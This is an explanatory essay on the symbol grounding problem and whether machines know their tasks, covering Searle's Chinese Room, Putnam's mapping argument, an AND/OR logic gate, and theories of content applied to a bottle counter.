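# Symbol grounding and whether a computer can know what task it performs

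## What it would mean for a computer to know its task

In the philosophy of mind and artificial intelligence, the symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols can have meaning for the system that uses them, and not only for the people who interpret them. Even ordinary machines raise this question. People routinely say that a chess program saw the threat to its queen, or that a production-line counter, which adds one each time a bottle passes its sensor, knows how many have gone by. They disagree about whether such statements are literally true. Some think a chess program does know, in a thin but real sense, that it is playing chess. Others think it only changes electrical states that its users read as chess, and that it knows no more about the game than the counter knows about bottles.

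The same puzzle arises without an electronic computer. In the 1940s the mathematician Alan Turing wrote a chess program for what he called a paper machine, a set of simple instructions in ordinary language that a person carries out by hand. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the operator need not know how to play chess, or even that strings such as "N–QB7" have anything to do with a game. If this person worked in a closed room and the strings were passed under the door, an observer outside with a board might well see good chess. It is not obvious who or what in that arrangement knows how to play, or whether anything does.

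### Symbols and what they are about

The psychologist Stevan Harnad named the problem. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) starts by defining a symbol system as a set of physical tokens with arbitrary shapes, such as scratches on paper or events in a digital computer. Explicit rules, themselves written in tokens, determine how the tokens combine and recombine based only on their shapes. Some tokens are atomic and others are strings of atomic tokens. It must be possible to interpret the whole system systematically, with its tokens standing for objects or describing states of affairs.

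This definition excludes a thermostat, which behaves as if it followed the rule "turn the furnace on below 70 degrees and off above 70" but contains no explicit statement of that rule. Harnad takes from Wittgenstein the distinction between following an explicit rule and merely behaving in accordance with one, and says the thermostat does the latter. He also excludes neural networks, because their patterns of connection do not decompose and recombine according to a formal syntax. The grounding problem still applies to networks, since one can ask whether a network's internal states mean anything to the network.

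Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics is what the symbols mean. In *Semantic Engines*, the philosopher John Haugeland (1981) explains how a machine can deal only in syntax and still be useful. He describes a computer as an automatic formal system, a device that moves the tokens of a formal game by itself and according to the rules. School algebra is such a game. A pupil who starts with a true equation, multiplies through and collects terms correctly will get another true equation, whatever the letters stand for. A machine can apply the same rules without access to what the letters mean, and if the starting formulas are true and the rules preserve truth, it will print only true formulas. So correct output is weak evidence that the output means anything to the computer.

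Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality, a term that has no special connection with intending. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, give the example that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. Intentionality is derived if it comes from an interpreter and original if it does not. A road sign's intentionality is derived, since the sign is about the road ahead only because people read it that way. The usual example of original intentionality is a driver's belief that the road bends, which seems to be about the road without anyone else having to interpret it.

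Daniel Dennett rejects this contrast. He holds that all intentionality is derived, including people's, because attributing beliefs and desires to anything is a way of predicting its behaviour, not a description of an intrinsic property. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) argues that Dennett's discussion fails to establish this for the contents of thoughts. Fred Dretske accepted that some states have genuine content but held that it depends on their history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that natural selection and learning produce such states, and that most machines have only counterfeits because they lack the right history. A machine that learns might have that kind of history.

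### Harnad's dictionary

Suppose someone has to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains unknown characters with other unknown characters, and looking those up leads to still more. Harnad calls this a merry-go-round and considers the task difficult but not hopeless. Cryptologists have done something similar with ancient scripts, which they could do because they already had a first language and knew a lot about the world.

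Harnad then supposes that the learner has to acquire Chinese as a *first* language, again from the dictionary alone. The learner now has no language to translate into and no experience to match the entries against, and Harnad thinks the task is impossible. He also thinks this case is the closer parallel to a purely symbolic model of the mind. An outsider who knows Chinese can interpret every entry, but that interpretation is, in his word, "parasitic" on meanings in people's heads. The symbol grounding problem is how the meaning of a symbol could rest on something other than more meaningless symbols.

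Defenders of symbolic models usually answered that symbols get their meaning when the system connects to the world in the right way. Harnad does not deny this, but he objects that "the right way" leaves nearly all of the difficulty unexplained, since picking out the objects that a symbol refers to is most of what a theory of cognition has to explain. (He proposed grounding the simplest symbols in learned sensory categories.) The dictionary example is therefore an argument against symbols alone. It leaves open how much connection to the world is enough, and whether a symbol for a number or a chess piece needs the same kind of connection as a symbol for a horse.

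### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, had made a closely related point a decade earlier. His immediate target was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man gets a badly burned hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. If a user asks whether he ate it, the program should print the answer a person would give, even though the story does not say. Some people concluded that such a machine literally understands the story. Searle used the term strong AI for the general position that running the right program is enough for understanding.

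He imagines himself locked in a room with two batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for correlating them. He knows no Chinese and identifies the characters entirely by shape. A third batch comes in, with more rules about which characters to send back. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call what he sends back answers, but he knows none of this. Eventually the rules become so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He is doing what the computer does, and he understands none of it. The argument, in a form close to the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is:

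1. If strong AI is true, some program would give an understanding of Chinese to anything that ran it.
2. A person could run any such program by hand without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle gave a more general version of the argument. Programs are purely syntactic, minds have semantic contents, and syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics, so no program is by itself sufficient for a mind. The argument depends mainly on the claim that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, which Searle supports with the Chinese room.

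The best-known objection is the systems reply. It concedes that the man does not understand Chinese but holds that the whole system does, which includes the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols and do all the calculations in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not know that any of the symbols referred to hamburgers.

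Searle considers whether the man in the Chinese room could contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese, and finds the two not remotely alike. The English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants, while the Chinese one has only rules about which squiggle follows which. He also asks what independent reason there is to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding. If the right inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough, his stomach would seem to understand too, since on some description it also processes information.

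Critics have not found this decisive. Ned Block and David Cole compare the man who memorises the program to a case of multiple personality, in which one person's ignorance of Chinese is little evidence about whether the other understands it. Haugeland objected in a 2002 paper that the man merely implements the system, and that facts about an implementer need not be true of what he implements. Harnad, however, thought the argument worked against the systems reply. The main question is whether "nothing here understands" follows from "the man does not understand". The memorising story makes the premise vivid, but whether the conclusion follows depends on how minds relate to the things that run them, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. The systems reply, for its part, shows only that the whole system could understand, and gives no reason to believe that it does.

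Another objection is that a running computer is a physical system with causes and effects, whereas a program on a shelf is only syntax. David Chalmers made the point with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and so following a recipe could never produce a crumbly cake. If causes matter, a token could get its meaning in two obvious ways. One is through its functional role, which is its relations to other tokens under the rules. An internal state might represent kiwis, for example, because of its links to states for "bird" and "flightless". The other is through a causal connection with actual kiwis, which would give the token reference, the relation between a symbol and the thing in the world that it stands for. Searle accepts neither account, and denies that adding a robot's camera and limbs to the program would help. He later argued that computation is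 itself observer-relative, meaning that a system computes only relative to someone's interpretation of it.

### Four ways to know a task

The phrase "knows what task it performs" has at least four meanings, and much of the disagreement about chess programs comes from confusing them.

The weakest sense in which a computer could know its task is that it performs the task reliably. People say that an automatic door knows when to open, or that an adding machine knows how to add and subtract but not how to divide. Searle regards these as metaphors, which come naturally because tools extend their users' purposes. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005) also separates performance from knowledge, using the case of someone who never learned arithmetic but follows instructions for pressing a calculator's keys. William Rapaport says that this person would be adding,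 but could still truthfully report not knowing how to add. Even this weakest sense assumes that there is a fact about which task the system is performing.

A system may also represent its task. The thermostat has no internal statement of its rule. A chess program can be different. Haugeland notes that checkmate has a precise definition, so a programmer can write an explicit test for it into the code. That test could reasonably count as representing what the program is supposed to bring about. A record of where the pieces stand is a weaker case, because it could represent the board completely without indicating what anyone is trying to do there.

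A person's ability to state the task they are performing is usually good evidence that they know it. It is weaker evidence in a machine, because any programmer can make a chess program print the sentence "I am playing chess". That sentence is a string of tokens like any other, open to the same doubt that the dictionary and the Chinese Room raise. It shows that the system knows its task only if the sentence, or the internal state that led to it, means something to the system. Knowing a task also doesn't require being able to state it, since a sheepdog can know what it is doing with the sheep without being able to say so.

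Finally, the task may be the system's own aim. If someone explains to Turing's operator that the strings are chess moves, the operator then represents the task, can state it, and understands the statement. But the operator may still not care who wins, in which case winning is only someone else's aim.

Four questions follow, and they make sense for any system from a logic gate to a language model:

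1. Is there a fact about which task the system performs?
2. Does anything inside the system represent that task?
3. Does that representation mean anything to the system?
4. Is the purpose the system's own?

### The questions applied to a pocket calculator

A calculator is simple enough to serve as an example for all four. Larry Hauser used one in a deliberately annoying argument: calculating is thinking, his pocket calculator Cal calculates, and so Cal thinks. He and Rapaport debated this in 1991 and agreed that Cal calculates.

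There may be no fact that a calculator adds rather than computes some other function. On Robert Cummins's account in *Interpretational Semantics*, a calculator adds if the plus function describes it. But other functions may describe it too. *Can Calculators Add?* (2021), a post by Conscience and Consciousness, adapts an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which a calculator cannot handle numbers above 100. The function "quus" gives the same results as plus for numbers below 100, and gives 5 once a number exceeds 100. Nothing the calculator does settles which of the two functions it computes. The post extends this conclusion to normal calculators, which also have a largest number they can take.

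The numerals can be reinterpreted too. Haugeland imagines a machine that prints strings such as "= 5 = 1 ÷", which is gibberish under the ordinary reading. One alternative code turns it into the false equation "9 ÷ 9 = 8". Another, in which "=" stands for one, "5" for plus, "1" for equals and "÷" for two, turns it into "1 + 1 = 2" and makes the machine's other outputs true as well. There are over a trillion ways to permute the fifteen tokens, and nearly all of them yield nonsense. Haugeland concludes that an interpretation which makes the outputs true is rare and reflects a real relation between the tokens and the numbers. This greatly restricts the choice of interpretation, but it does not help decide between plus and quus, because they agree on every sum the poor calculator can do. Dretske had a different doubt. He held that adding machines do not literally add at all, and that people do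 the adding by using them.

Even if Cal adds, it may not represent adding. Rapaport suggests that Cal has internal data structures for numbers and links its operation keys to operations wired into the hardware. That gives it representations of what it works on. It is much less clear that anything in Cal represents the task, because the addition procedure could be built into the circuits, as the thermostat's rule is built into the thermostat. Rapaport himself says that Cal cannot reasonably be said to know what adding is, or what the number 1 is.

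Opinions differ widely on whether the symbols mean anything to the machine. Searle writes of a computer that answers "4" to "2 plus 2" that "it has no idea that '4' means 4". Hauser replies that nobody perceives the number two the way they perceive a dog, so a causal theory of meaning can demand at most an ability to apply numerals in counting. A person cut off from all outside sensation could still count breaths. If that is enough for the person, he argues, then counting key presses and repetitions of a loop should be enough for Cal. Rapaport objects that Cal cannot count its key presses. He prefers to say that it connects the numerals on its keys with the numbers inside it, but he admits in passing that the numbers inside are arguably numerals too. He does not think this matters. It would matter very much to Harnad, because linking numerals only to other numerals does not give any of them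 meaning.

One reason to doubt that calculating is Cal's own purpose is that Cal does not choose its sums. Rapaport observes that calculators can do things nobody deliberately programmed. On many models, entering a number, pressing "×" and then pressing "=" repeatedly raises the number to a power, and the manual often does not mention it. But an undocumented ability is not a purpose, and Rapaport counts Cal's inability to set its own problems as one of the things that separate it from a thinker in the full sense. Hauser is suspicious of the demand for autonomy because he doubts that anyone could verify it in other people. His argument does not require Cal to be autonomous, since he claims only that Cal has at least one kind of contentful state and expressly does not claim that it is an autonomous self.

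## A logic gate that computes AND or OR

The circuits of a pocket calculator consist mostly of logic gates, small devices that combine signals with two possible values. A single gate is a clearer test than the whole calculator of whether there is a fact about which function a machine computes. The doubt about plus and quus depends on sums too large for the calculator to attempt, whereas a gate with two inputs has only four input combinations, and a person can check them all with a voltmeter.

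*From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) describes a gate whose output is at 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts. The first three columns below show its physical behaviour. The other two show each row as TRUE (T) and FALSE (F) values, first with 5 volts as TRUE and then with 0 volts as TRUE.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | 5 V as TRUE | 0 V as TRUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | F, F gives F | T, T gives T |
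| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | F, T gives F | T, F gives T |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | T, F gives F | F, T gives T |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | T, T gives T | F, F gives F |

If 5 volts counts as TRUE, the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the gate computes AND. If 0 volts counts as TRUE, the output is true when at least one input is true, so the gate computes OR. The gate is physically the same in both cases.

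The swap works because "both lamps are lit" is false exactly when at least one lamp is unlit. But relabelling cannot make the gate compute every function. If each of its three wires can be labelled independently, the eight possible labellings yield eight different functions, including "not both" and "neither". None of the eight is "one or the other but not both", because that function's truth table has two true rows and two false ones, while this gate's table always has one row that differs from the other three. Engineers also usually want the output of one gate to feed the input of the next, which requires the same convention on every wire and leaves only AND and OR.

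The choice of label can matter less in larger circuits. Bishop and Nasuto accept that a more complex system has fewer consistent readings, though they insist that its function still depends on the mapping. A full adder, for example, is the standard circuit that adds two binary digits and a carry. If one input is high and two are low, its sum wire goes high and its carry wire stays low. With high as 1, the result reads as 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. With low as 1, it reads as 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Both readings are correct for every other input too. So the calculator's gates could be ambiguous between AND and OR even though its adding circuit adds on either reading.

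Bishop and Nasuto credit the example to *Abstract Platforms of Computation* (Spencer, Roesch and colleagues, 2013), which they co-wrote, but that paper does not contain the swap. It says only that people may read 5 volts in a memory circuit as a 1 and 0 volts as a 0, and that the circuit is oblivious to the meaning. A version of the swap appears in *Abstract Procedures and the Physical World* (Schweizer and Jablonski, 2013), a paper from the same symposium. Its example is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. If the machine computes OR, it can equally well be said to compute AND if "0" is taken to mean true and "1" false. Other papers credit the gate to Oron Shagrir, Mark Sprevak and Bishop's earlier work.

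### Searle's wall

The swap only reinterprets two states that the gate is assumed to have. Searle went further and argued that observers supply the states as well. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he wrote that any object is a digital computer under some description and suggested that the molecules in his wall could count as running the word processor WordStar. Spencer and colleagues point out that he meant this as an absurd consequence of other people's theories of computation.

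Schweizer and Jablonski defend the general idea. Physical processes are continuous, so someone has to decide which ranges of voltage count as the same state before there are any 0s and 1s to manipulate. They think only human convention can bridge the gap between physics and syntax, or the one between syntax and meaning. For them, being a computer is like being a table. Whether something meets the criteria for a table may have an objective answer, but the criteria come from human practices, not from the arrangement of the matter.

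They also think that two interpretations are enough to show that there is no objective fact about whether the gate is "actually" computing AND or OR. This doesn't seem to follow, because it may be an objective fact that the gate computes AND relative to one labelling and also an objective fact that it computes OR relative to the other. "The gate computes AND" would then be an incomplete statement, like "the staircase leads up", which doesn't specify the end you start from.

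A different objection is that a computer cannot consist of syntax alone. In *Computers Aren’t Syntax All the Way Down*, Bozşahin (2018) notes that even an abstract Turing machine's basic operations, such as reading, writing and moving along the tape, are actions and not further symbols. He thinks Searle misrepresented the computer by leaving them out. Bozşahin is right that something happens in a running machine that no interpreter provides. But his own account still maps physical properties to symbols, with low voltage standing for 0 in his example, so it does not remove the choice between AND and OR.

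### Putnam's mapping

In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam did more than almost anyone to establish the view that mental states are computational states. He turned against it in the appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), arguing that any open physical system (one that its surroundings can affect) realises every finite automaton over a finite period. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each, and the ones in Putnam's argument have no inputs.

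Schweizer and Jablonski illustrate the argument with an automaton that has four states, A, B, C and D. Its table says that A leads to B, B to C, C to B, and D to B. Started in A, it goes through A, B, C, B, C, B and continues to alternate. To show that Searle's wall runs this automaton between 12:00 and 12:06, one proceeds as follows:

1. Work out the sequence for the first six steps, which is A, B, C, B, C, B.
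2. Divide the six minutes into six intervals of one minute.
3. Give the label A to every physical state the wall passes through in the first minute, B to those in the second, C to those in the third, and so on. B then covers everything that happens in the second, fourth and sixth minutes.
4. Check that no physical state has two labels. The heat motion of the molecules and the influence of the surroundings ensure that the wall never returns to exactly the same state, so none does.

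Under these labels, the wall went from A to B and then to C, as the table requires. With other labels, it would run a different automaton, and any other object that never repeats a state would also work. Putnam concluded that saying a thing has a certain functional organisation adds nothing to saying that it behaves as if it had one.

### Replies to Putnam

The table for this automaton also has a line for D, but the wall was never in D. Chalmers and others objected that a real implementation must cover what would have happened as well as what did happen. If a calculator shows 4 after "2 + 2", it must also be true that it would have shown 5 after "2 + 3". Putnam's labels cover only one run. Critics also asked for a proper causal regularity between each state and the next, and for reliability, meaning that the same starting state leads to the same run again, but nobody can reset a wall to the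 state it was in at noon.

There is an answer to this, known as the "clock and dial" argument. Suppose the object contains one part that reliably goes through a series of states (a clock) and another that stays wherever someone sets it (a dial). The labels now belong to pairs, each made up of a dial setting and a time:

| Dial setting | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Minute 5 | Minute 6 |
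|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | B | C | B |
| 2 | B | C | B | C | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | C | B | C | B |
| 4 | D | B | C | B | C | B |

Every possible starting state, including D, now has a physical counterpart, and one can repeat any run by resetting the dial and the clock. Schweizer and Jablonski admit that some objects may lack these two parts, but think a large class has them.

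This does meet the demand for an automaton with no inputs and no internal structure. The obvious remedy is to require more structure. A word processor's state has many parts, such as the characters in a document, and one can require each part to correspond to a separate piece of the machine and to affect the others as the program specifies. A dial that stays fixed while a clock runs cannot meet that requirement.

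Schweizer and Jablonski reply that, for a formalism as rich as the Turing machine, no physical system can fully meet the requirement about inputs it never actually receives, so we can use the requirement only to measure how well a system approximates the formalism. This may well be true, but a laptop approximates a word processor much better than a wall does, and that difference is enough for the critics' argument.

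Jack Copeland's objection, as Spencer and colleagues report it, is that the wall's labelling can be drawn up only after someone has seen both the history of the wall and the run of the program, and that it is useless at any other time. The labels supply all the computation, so any other object could replace the wall. Copeland calls a labelling "honest" if it stays the same over time and leaves most of the dynamics to the object. Spencer and colleagues partly agree with him, since they deny that a wall could run a word processor. They think that a sundial does compute the time, because its maker has arranged the shadow and the markings so that a fixed reading works every day.

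Schweizer and Jablonski show that the mapping also works for systems of differential equations. One matches each moment in the wall's history with a point on the trajectory that the equations describe, and the wall would then "realise" the motion of a planet just as it realises the automaton. They take this as further evidence that observers project abstract structures onto matter. One could equally take it as a sign that labels chosen one moment at a time are too easy to assign to show anything, since few people would conclude that an observer decides whether a planet moves in an ellipse.

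So Putnam's claim does not hold for every object and every program. But the AND/OR gate passes all these tests on both readings. The two labellings are fixed in advance, cover all four inputs, have the same physical causes behind them, and will work equally well tomorrow, so Copeland would have to call both honest.

### What could decide between AND and OR

Gualtiero Piccinini and Marcin Miłkowski have developed mechanistic accounts of computation, which start from the machine rather than the mapping. A mechanism is an organised set of parts whose activities together produce some result, and it computes only if computing is its function. Piccinini distinguishes systems that compute from systems that a computer can merely model, so an accurate simulation of a hurricane does not make the hurricane a computer. Miłkowski grounds the functions of evolved mechanisms in natural selection, which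 needs no designer or interpreter. The requirement of a function is another good reason to deny that the wall computes, since none of its parts has the function of taking it from A to B.

A gate's function does little to settle whether it computes AND or OR. Bishop and Nasuto object that a mechanism with a single function can still have incompatible computational descriptions, depending on which physical states count as which computational ones. They say natural selection favours mechanisms that do something useful, but does not determine which computational description applies to them. The gate seems to support their objection. If a factory makes it to give a high output only for two high inputs, that behaviour fits AND when high counts as 1 and fits OR equally well when high counts as 0.

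A mechanist could accept this and say that the gate computes a single function, from two voltage levels to a third, for which people have two names. That restores a single answer, and it is probably the best one for a gate in a box of spare parts. But this means that such a gate does not compute a logical function, only a function of voltages that people can use as either AND or OR.

Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, argues instead for a semantic view of computation, on which what a system represents helps determine what it computes. He draws on cases of simultaneous implementation, where one system fits several computational structures at once. If 5 volts represents TRUE, the gate computes AND. This would decide the question, but only for a gate whose voltages already represent something. Searle and Harnad treat symbols as coming before meaning, but on the semantic view a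 system may not perform any definite computation until it represents something.

That meaning could come from use. *When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2013) defines computing as using a physical system to predict the result of an abstract process. In Bozşahin's adaptation of this account, the user encodes the problem in physical states, lets the device run, and decodes the result. Suppose the first input is TRUE and the second is FALSE. If 5 volts represents TRUE, the user applies 5 and 0 volts, gets 0 volts, and decodes it as FALSE, the right answer for AND. If 0 volts represents TRUE, the user applies 0 and 5 volts, again gets 0 volts, and decodes it as TRUE, the right answer for OR. On this account, the function the gate computes depends on the code in use.

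Bishop and Nasuto cite Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores for the similar view that a computation has meaning only within some human practice. Winograd and Flores discuss programs that produced circular patterns on a screen although nothing in their design involved circles. An observer could say afterwards that such a program was "drawing a circle". Bishop's own example is a chess program that could also control a strip of coloured lights.

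The gate's surroundings can help determine whether it computes AND or OR, even with no one there to interpret it. Suppose a paper cutter has two safety buttons, each of which puts 5 volts on its wire while pressed, and the blade drops when the gate's output is at 5 volts. The blade then drops only if the operator is pressing both buttons, which looks like AND. Now suppose an identical gate is in a fire alarm with two smoke detectors. Each detector holds its wire at 5 volts in clear air and lets it fall to 0 in smoke, and a siren sounds when the gate's output is at 0 volts. The siren then sounds if either detector senses smoke, which looks like OR.

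A critic could still describe the alarm as computing AND, because the siren stays silent exactly when both rooms are clear. The wiring fixes which voltage goes with smoke, but not whether smoke or clear air counts as TRUE. That choice doesn't seem to affect the task, though, because "sound if there is smoke in either room, and otherwise stay silent" and "stay silent if both rooms are clear, and otherwise sound" are the same instruction. So there can be a fact about which task the gate performs in the alarm, even if calling it AND or OR is a matter of convention.

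That fact depends partly on people. If a detector sticks at 5 volts in thick smoke, that counts as a failure only because someone installed the alarm to warn of fires. But what people made something for is still a fact, and a passer-by cannot change it by thinking of the alarm differently.

### Lerchner's abstraction fallacy

Alexander Lerchner revived the observer-relative view in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), which Google DeepMind published on its website in March. He argues that symbolic computation is a description of a physical process, not something intrinsic to it, and that the description depends on a "mapmaker". This is an active, experiencing agent who, in his account, has to "alphabetize" continuous physics by dividing it into a finite set of meaningful states. The fallacy is to mistake the description for something in the physics. Lerchner mainly argues against the idea that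 running the right program could make a machine conscious, but his premise about computation applies to a logic gate as much as to a language model.

Bishop and Nasuto defend him, while noting that much of this is older than his paper. They also argue, against the mechanists, that if two physically different machines perform the same computation, the computation cannot be identical with either machine. It must be something the machines share, and therefore an abstract type. Bishop and Nasuto think a mapmaker is needed to say which physical systems belong to that type. Taking the mechanism into account makes the type narrower but no less abstract.

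Ryota Kanai sums up the opposite view: "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." People choose whether to call a voltage 1 or 0, but one voltage constrains another whatever anyone calls them. Bishop and Nasuto concede this about each individual machine but reply that "the right causal organisation" is again an abstract type. The reply is not very convincing, because a type can be abstract without depending on an observer. Two gates from different factories that both give a high output only when both inputs are high share that property whether or not anybody groups them together, just as two pebbles can both be round.

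*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) suggests that one could specify such an organisation by asking which variables matter, which interventions reveal them and which readings define the mechanism. For the gate, this means raising and lowering each input and measuring the output. The result is the table of voltages, without the columns for TRUE and FALSE. So Kanai's distinction preserves the claim that the gate has a definite causal structure but does not settle whether the gate computes AND or OR.

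Lerchner's claim that an agent has to divide the physics into states also underrates what engineers do. They design the gate so that an input slightly above or below 5 volts produces almost the same output as exactly 5 volts, and likewise near 0, so they aren't simply reading two states into a smooth range. Spencer and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the observer-relative view, describe a digital computer as a "severely constrained dynamical system". These constraints are physical and don't depend on anyone knowing what the machine is for.

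*Computation Enables Action* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the mapmaker also raises a problem, because it must itself be part of the brain. If the brain needs another mapmaker to divide its activity into meaningful states, the series of mapmakers never ends. Otherwise, at least one physical system can do this for itself, and Lerchner has to explain why no machine could. Bishop and Nasuto answer that living things maintain themselves and have something at stake, which leads into the debate over consciousness.

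The mapmaker probably doesn't have to experience anything to settle the narrower question of what a gate computes. Horsman and colleagues also make computation depend on a user, which they call a computational entity, but they deny that it has to be human or conscious. Spencer and colleagues allow the observer to be another machine. In the fire alarm, the siren gives the two voltages different roles just by responding to 0 volts and not to 5.

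A logic gate has no internal record of AND or OR. Its rule, like the thermostat's, exists only in its construction. Because the gate contains no representation of its task, nothing inside it could mean anything to it. The alarm's purpose belongs to the people who installed it.

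## A counter on a production line

A production-line counter keeps a record that changes with events outside the machine, whereas a logic gate's output depends only on its present inputs. The counter is one of the simplest devices with an internal state that seems to be about something in the world.

A hypothetical bottling plant counts bottles with a lamp that shines a narrow beam across the conveyor belt at a sensor. Each bottle briefly blocks the beam, and the sensor sends one electrical pulse to a register, a row of eight cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. The cells have 256 possible combinations, which represent the numbers 0 to 255 in binary. Each pulse adds one to the number. At 255 all the cells hold 1, and the next pulse turns them all back to 0. If the register starts at 0, it holds 300 − 256 = 44 (00101100 in binary) after 300 bottles.

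Whether 44 is a mistake depends on what people use the number for. As a total for the day, it is 256 too low. But if the plant stacks its bottles on pallets of 256, 44 is the number of bottles on the unfinished pallet. Unlike the calculator in the dispute over plus and quus, this machine reaches the disputed point, and everyone can see what it does there, but they still can't tell from that whether the return to zero is a fault.

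### What the number counts

Several things happen each time the number goes up by one. A bottle passes, something interrupts the beam, and a pulse reaches the register. If the filling machine releases a bottle every two seconds, the line has also run for another two seconds, and a manager could read 44 as 88 seconds of work. While everything goes smoothly, these four readings agree, so watching the counter work normally will not show which of them is right. They disagree when something unusual happens:

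| Event | Bottles | Beam breaks | Pulses | Two-second periods of running | Added to the register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bottle passes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two touching bottles pass | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A worker's sleeve crosses the beam | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A faulty wire produces a stray pulse | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The line runs for two seconds without a bottle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

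The register matches the number of pulses in every row, which might suggest that it counts pulses. Even then, its number could be wrong, because a pulse could be too weak to move it. If we say instead that the register counts only the pulses that move it, the number could never be wrong, but 44 would mean only that the register had advanced 44 times since it last read zero.

An account of what a state represents has to allow for misrepresentation, in which a state represents something that is not the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing along a street and takes it for a cat. The target of the person's mental state is the crumpled paper, and its content is "cat". The error is the mismatch between the two.

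The touching bottles fit this description. If the register counts bottles, the target is a pair of bottles but the content of its single step is "one more bottle", so it has miscounted. If the register counts beam breaks, the target is one interruption and the content is "one more interruption", which is correct. So the counter makes a mistake only if something makes "bottles" the right reading.

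### Causal theories of content

The number may be about whatever causes it to change. Causal theories of content apply this idea to the mind. They start from the idea that thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause the mental representations of dogs (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal theories of mental content*, 2010). The counter seems to meet this standard, since bottles cause its number to rise.

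A sleeve in the beam or a stray pulse from a faulty wire also raises the count, just as a bottle does. If the number is about whatever makes it rise, then it is about bottles or sleeves or stray pulses, and counting a sleeve is not a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem because the content becomes a list joined by "or".

Fred Dretske, whose doubts about adding machines came up earlier, did more than most to develop the causal approach. He distinguished what a sign naturally means from what it has the function of meaning. A ringing doorbell naturally means that someone is pressing the button only if the circuit is working. If a short circuit makes it ring, the ring doesn't naturally mean that anyone is at the door. Natural meaning therefore can't be false. In *Representation in Digital Systems*, the philosopher Müller draws a similar line between information and representation.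 He defines information as whatever one can learn from the causal history of an event, and holds that it is always true, whereas a representation may be false. In his terms, a liar misrepresents the world to people rather than giving them false information.

The counter's natural meaning therefore helps little with the touching bottles. We can call that event a miscount only if we say that the register has the function of indicating bottles. Dretske brought in functions, but according to the notes to the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, this blurs the line between causal theories and theories based on purpose.

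Jerry Fodor tried to explain error without appealing to functions. In his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*, he proposed what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the asymmetric dependency theory, which he refined in 1990. Suppose someone mistakes a cow for a horse and says "horse". According to Fodor, cows can cause this only because the word is already connected to horses, whereas horses would cause people to say "horse" even if nobody ever confused them with cows. On his theory, this one-way dependence identifies horses as what the word is about.

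This test does not pick out bottles as what the counter counts. Sleeves and bottles both cause pulses because they block light. If either were perfectly transparent, the other would still move the register. Neither connection depends on the other, but both depend on the interruption of the beam, so the test seems to favour beam breaks. The pulses do depend on bottles if we include the engineers, who would not have put a sensor there without bottles to count. But that dependence runs through people's plans, which Fodor wanted to leave out of his account of the mind.

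A causal theory also has to exclude some causes that involve no error. The question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" may bring dogs to mind. As the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry point out, the person has no false belief, yet the resulting thought is about dogs, not the question. Likewise, a technician might send ten test pulses to the register before the shift begins. Nobody would call this a miscount of bottles or conclude that the register represents presses of a test button.

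### What the counter is for

Teleological theories of content hold that what a state represents depends on a function. They take the notion of function from biology, where something can have a function and fail to perform it. For example, the pineal gland has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin, and a damaged gland still has that function even if it can no longer secrete any. These theories can treat misrepresentation in a similar way. Registering the sleeve is a mistake because the counter has the function of registering bottles, even though it sometimes registers other things.

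Larry Wright gave an influential definition of function in the 1970s. On his account, the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there, and X is there because it results in Z. The counter provides a bottle count, and it is there because it provides one. Wright meant the definition to cover both artifacts and organs, but it also covers effects that are not functions. Suppose a man grips a live pole and the current stops him from letting go. His grip allows the current to flow, and the grip persists because the current flows, but conducting electricity is not the grip's function. Wright accepted this counterexample and amended the definition.

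Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tie functions more closely to selection. Roughly, an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its type did that caused natural selection to preserve them. Other writers allow other kinds of selection, including learning within a lifetime, and the training of a neural network might be another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that a theory of this type would be circular if it relied on anyone's intentions to explain how minds come to have content in the first place. The counter's function, however, comes from people who already have thoughts about bottles, so its content is derived.

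These theories also differ over which function matters. PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content* mentions the functions of the mechanisms that produce a state, those that use it, and the state itself. Dretske emphasises what a state has the function of indicating, while Millikan emphasises what the mechanisms that use it need it to correspond to.

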